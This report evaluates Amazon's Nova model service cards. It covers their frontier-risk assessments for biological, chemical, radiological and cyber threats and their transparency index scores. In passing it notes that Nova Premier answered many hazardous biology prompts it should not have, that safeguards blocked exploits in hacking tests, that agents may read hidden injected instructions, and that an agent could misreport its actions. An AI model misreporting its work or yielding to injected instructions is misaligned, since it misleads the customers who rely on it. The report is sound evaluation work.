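Amazon commits not to deploy a model that reaches a threshold until it has put appropriate safeguards in place. It also promises to publish information about these evaluations when it launches a frontier model, in documents "such as model service cards."

The thresholds are far higher than the standard in the CBRN sentence. A model could make dangerous information much easier to find and still be unable to guide a novice all the way to a working weapon. Finding that a model is below the threshold therefore doesn't support the claim that it gives no extra access.

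### The assessment of Nova Premier

The fullest evidence is in two papers by Amazon staff. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, assessed Nova Premier. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, did the same for its successor. Both papers came out after the launch of the model they cover. The second gives these scores on public benchmarks:

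| Benchmark | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP-Chem | The same for chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Correcting an error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | Open-ended questions on laboratory procedures | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting difficult virology work | 15% | 30% | 29% |

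The biggest gains over Nova Pro are on tests of practical laboratory work. Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite both score higher on the virology test than expert virologists, who average 22.1% even with internet access. This is hard to reconcile with AWS's comparison to "paid experts," although solving laboratory problems on a test is very different from building a weapon.

For Nova Premier, the outside assessor Nemesys Insights then selected 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each response. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 78 directly. The experts judged that it should definitely not have answered 44 of those 78. Krishna and colleagues report that the model answered 61% of all the prompts it should definitely not have answered. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6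 for completeness. Nemesys concluded from this "limited exploratory analysis" that Nova Premier had a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

Amazon reports that over 90% of its Nova models' responses were safe. A customer who read only the card would think the models much safer than this other result suggests. Both results can be true, because a filter that catches a request for bomb instructions may miss a technical question that only a biologist would recognize as dangerous.

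A different weakness of the cyber tests is that their scores may partly measure the model's safeguards. Nova Premier had more security knowledge than Nova Pro but did no better on 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. In one exercise, content filters stopped it before it produced the final exploit. The paper suggests that safety training, rather than a lack of knowledge, explains some of the other failures. If so, an attacker who got around the safeguards might achieve more. In the framework, Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations," which should measure the most a model can do.

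METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised a similar concern in its review of the tests of automated AI research. It noted that filters were active during simulated research scenarios and recommended repeating some of the tests without them. METR still concluded that Nova Premier had not reached the threshold, and the evidence for this conclusion is strong. METR rescored the model's work on six machine-learning tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution.

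In Amazon's simulations, automated judges flagged behavior for review in 56% of scenarios for Nova Premier and 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon's reviewers decided none of the flagged behavior crossed a threshold. The paper concludes that Nova Premier is safe for public release. That conclusion seems reasonable for AI research, but for biology it rests on a small study with worrying results.

### Nova 2 Lite and later models

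Nemesys ran a much larger study for Nova 2 Lite, with nearly 800 participants. It again found the model below the overall CBRN threshold, but this time it also found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological threats. Help from the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring on these topics. Krishna and colleagues don't give the size of the effect or report a repeat of the study with the new safeguards.

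This finding contradicts the CBRN sentence in the Nova 2 Lite card, at least for the model as Nemesys tested it. AWS may have written the card before it had the result, since Amazon's technical report from the same month describes the assessments as continuing. But AWS says its cards will evolve, and this result is a good reason to revise the Nova 2 Lite card.

The paper's findings on the other two thresholds are more reassuring. Nova 2 Lite improved by 7.5% over Nova Pro on the 40 hacking exercises, mostly on easy ones, and often needed guidance. Amazon's testers also tried it on realistic practice networks and found that it gave a moderately skilled attacker no material help. METR judged the model to be below the threshold for AI research, but relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon had shared, so its statement is more a check on Amazon's interpretation than an independent test.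 METR did get extra information that helped it rule out the possibility that Amazon had badly underestimated the model. Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it pays its outside evaluators, and named METR and Nemesys among them.

Amazon says in its technical report that two other models in the family, Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni, are below all three thresholds, but it gives no scores. In the Nova 2 Lite paper, Amazon promises safety reports on later Nova models as they become generally available. It has since added a speech model, Nova 2.5 Sonic, but does not appear to have published another such assessment.

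## How the cards compare with other developers' model cards and system cards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) is the fullest outside comparison of what Amazon and other developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Amazon answered the disclosure survey about Nova Premier for the third edition.

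### How the index works

The researchers assess each company on one flagship model. They check its public disclosures against 100 yes-or-no indicators and award one point for each indicator the company satisfies. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover what happens after release.

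Two researchers score every indicator independently and discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. Companies then see their scores and can reply with corrections or new information. These replies raised the average total by almost ten points.

There is no partial credit. Amazon got no point for naming the kinds of chips that trained the Nova models, because it did not say how many it used. It also got no point on the survey's question about the size of Nova Premier's training data, which it answered with the maximum length of a prompt.

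A score measures disclosure, not safety. All indicators count equally, so disclosing how much water training used counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests. Stanford CRFM also awards points for answers that may be wrong. It gave Amazon a point for stating that it provides no specialized access to Nova models, a category that includes early access. But Amazon says in the same survey that outside customers tried Nova Premier in a private beta for four to five weeks before its release.

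### Titan Text in 2023 and 2024

In the first edition, Amazon scored 12, the lowest of ten companies. Amazon objected that Titan Text was still in private preview and that judging its transparency was premature, according to Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023). The objection was reasonable. AWS published the first Titan Text card the following month, when the models became generally available.

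By May 2024 Amazon's score had risen to 41, this time for Titan Text Express. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) shows that Amazon went from 20% to 80% on capabilities, from 33% to 83% on basic facts about the model, from zero to 50% on training methods, and from zero to 43% on risks. A service card covers all of these subjects, so the new card probably helped. But the scoring procedure had also changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 companies submitted reports and could reveal new information in them. All 14 companies did so, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024).

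Amazon earned almost no points for what went into the model, with none of the ten for data, none of the seven for computing power, and one of the seven for the people who label and write training data. Its larger rivals did only slightly better. Google got zero for data, Anthropic one and OpenAI two, and all three got one point for computing power. IBM, however, got six for data and all seven for computing power.

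### Nova Premier in 2025

Nova Premier scored 39 out of 100, which put Amazon sixth of 13 companies. It earned 6 of the 34 points for resources, 15 of the 30 for the model and 18 of the 36 for what happens after release.

Amazon earned the point for listing the risks it considered because its service card names five groups: frontier risks (the three subjects in Amazon's safety framework), safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. The next point required test results for most of these groups. Amazon had numbers only for frontier risks and safety, so the researchers did not award the point.

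Amazon needed numbers for one more of the five groups to reach a majority. AWS had published fairness and robustness scores for Titan Text Premier a year earlier, so it fell short of a standard it had met before. The Nova 2 Lite card again includes a fairness figure. If the researchers applied the same rule to that model and counted the later assessment of its frontier risks, Amazon would have numbers for three groups.

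Amazon also earned a point for naming the outside organizations it pays to test for risks. Besides METR and Nemesys, they include the Gomes Group, which worked on chemical threats, and Deloitte, which assessed knowledge related to biological weapons. But Amazon lost a separate point for not disclosing the terms of this work, which can determine whether a tester may publish bad results without Amazon's permission.

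### Amazon and its rivals

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | Not included | 64 | 95 |
| Average of all companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Amazon's drop from 41 to 39 doesn't show that it became more secretive, because the indicators changed. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from old ones and kept nine unchanged. Many of the revised indicators are stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the capabilities it trained for.

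Comparisons within one edition are more reliable, though still imperfect. In 2025, Amazon, OpenAI, Google and IBM wrote their own reports, while the researchers compiled Anthropic's (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher, so Anthropic's seven-point lead over Amazon may understate the difference.

The totals also don't show what matters most for safety. The next table gives some individual results for Nova Premier, Anthropic's Claude 4, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and IBM's Granite 3.3. These models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the companies may have changed their practices since.

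| Did the company disclose... | Amazon | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the training data? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The computing power used in training? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Test results for most of the risks it listed? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The outside parties it hired to test for risks? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
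| Which safeguards address which risks? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| How well the safeguards work? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Amazon has a higher total than OpenAI but satisfied fewer of the ten indicators on risks and safeguards. IBM satisfied nine of these, Anthropic and OpenAI seven each, Amazon five and Google three. Amazon scored higher than OpenAI on the remaining indicators overall, partly because it disclosed more about how it built the model.

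Many developers omit the kinds of numbers missing from Amazon's cards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that no standardized data exists for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability over time. But Amazon does publish its cards promptly. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Google was so late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned it, and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

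### The card and Amazon's other documents

The index gives Amazon credit for a disclosure wherever it appears. A customer who reads only the service card sees much less. For Nova 2 Lite, the division looks like this:

| Subject | Service card | Amazon's other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Four kinds of source, without names or amounts | More subjects covered in the EU summary |
| Knowledge cutoff | No date | October 2025, in the Bedrock documentation |
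| Harmful responses | Over 98% safe on one unpublished test set | No comparable figure in the technical report |
| Over-refusal | No rate | No rate in the technical report |
| Dangerous capabilities | A sentence on CBRN, without scores | Test scores in a 2026 paper |
| Deception and similar behavior | No tests | No threshold in the safety framework |
| Outside testers | Described but not named | Several named, including METR and Nemesys |
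| Guidance to customers | Eleven topics | More detail in the Nova user guide |

The other documents fill several of the card's gaps, but not the missing over-refusal rate.

The lack of deception tests is a serious gap because AWS offers Nova 2 Lite for agents, which take actions on a customer's behalf. An agent that misreports what it has done could cause a lot of damage without writing anything toxic. The index doesn't penalize this gap because the researchers check test results against each company's own list of risks, and a company can leave deception off its list.

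### The case for Amazon's form

Much of the difference between the documents comes from their purpose. A system card sets out the evidence on whether a model was safe enough to release. A service card is closer to a manual for a business choosing a service or setting it up, and the Nova 2 Lite card is a good manual.

AWS explains two settings that control how varied the model's answers are. Temperature runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the same prompt produces nearly the same completion each time, which helps with debugging, while higher values allow less likely wording. Top p restricts the model to the most likely tokens, whose combined probability can't exceed the top p value. If four candidate tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a top p of 0.8 leaves only the first two.

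AWS also gives practical advice on running an application. It tells customers to turn off extended thinking for simple factual questions and to test again if the prompts they receive change. It advises customers who build agents to filter any content the agent reads that they don't control, since it may contain hidden instructions. AWS also warns that fine-tuning can affect the model's safety and fairness, and asks for human review where a decision affects someone's rights or access to essential services.

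The card also describes a legal commitment by AWS to provide uncapped coverage if a third party claims that the output of a generally available Nova model infringes its intellectual property. This may matter more than benchmark results to a business deciding whether to publish generated text.

AWS calls safety "a shared responsibility" between itself and its customers. This is sensible, because a bank's support chatbot and a tool for writing horror stories need different restrictions. AWS also describes the model's limitations plainly enough for a manager without technical training to follow.

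Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and IBM each satisfied all five of the index's indicators on safeguards and documentation for people who build on their models. Amazon's format has the advantage of putting advice for these builders in the same document as the model's limits and some of its test results.

### The case against it

The cards' purpose doesn't explain every omission. Over-refusal matters at least as much to a business as to someone reviewing a release decision, because a model that rejects ordinary requests will annoy the business's customers. Businesses that loosen the filters or fine-tune the model would also benefit from results with and without safeguards.

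Business customers don't need less evidence in general, either. Wan and colleagues found that the three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They suggest that a company that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it wants to know more about it. Amazon is in the same group but scored 27 points below AI21 Labs, the next lowest in that group. IBM's score is strong evidence that a developer focused on businesses can be this transparent, although one company that declined to take part argued that this kind of transparency is inappropriate for such developers.

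IBM disclosed its licensed data sources, gave outsiders access to its training data, and estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. IBM may have had less to lose from disclosure than Amazon would. Granite's weights are public and $10 million is a small budget for a foundation model, so the details are probably worth less to a competitor than Amazon's would be. The risk of helping competitors could justify some secrecy about how Amazon trains its models, but it is a poor reason to withhold safety results.

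The most serious objection to the cards is that outsiders can't repeat the safety tests. Amazon was more open about its capability tests for Nova Premier, publishing prompts, though not code, for 12 of the 16 benchmarks it reported. It released neither prompts nor code for the risk tests. Harmful prompts are riskier to publish than math problems, but Amazon could let an outside tester run the private tests and publish the scores.

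The other main problem is that the evidence is scattered. A customer looking for Amazon's disclosures about Nova Premier would need the service card for the list of risks, the technical report for capabilities, the risk assessment for dangerous capabilities, the safety framework for the thresholds and the user guide for the change log. Amazon gave the length of the private beta only in its answers to Stanford CRFM. Amazon may also have trouble keeping track of what it has disclosed. It told the CRFM researchers that it doesn't disclose the name of its web crawler, but its notes for website owners name Amazonbot.

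Developers can reasonably split their disclosures across documents, as OpenAI did when it published an addendum to its GPT-5 system card on sensitive conversations. The harm comes when the short document is more reassuring than the long one, as with the CBRN sentence in the Nova 2 Lite card and the later finding on radiological threats. The card lists sources of further information for customers, including the technical report and AWS's educational blogs, but not the risk assessments. AWS could fix much of this without changing the card's form by adding a link to each assessment and a few lines on its results.
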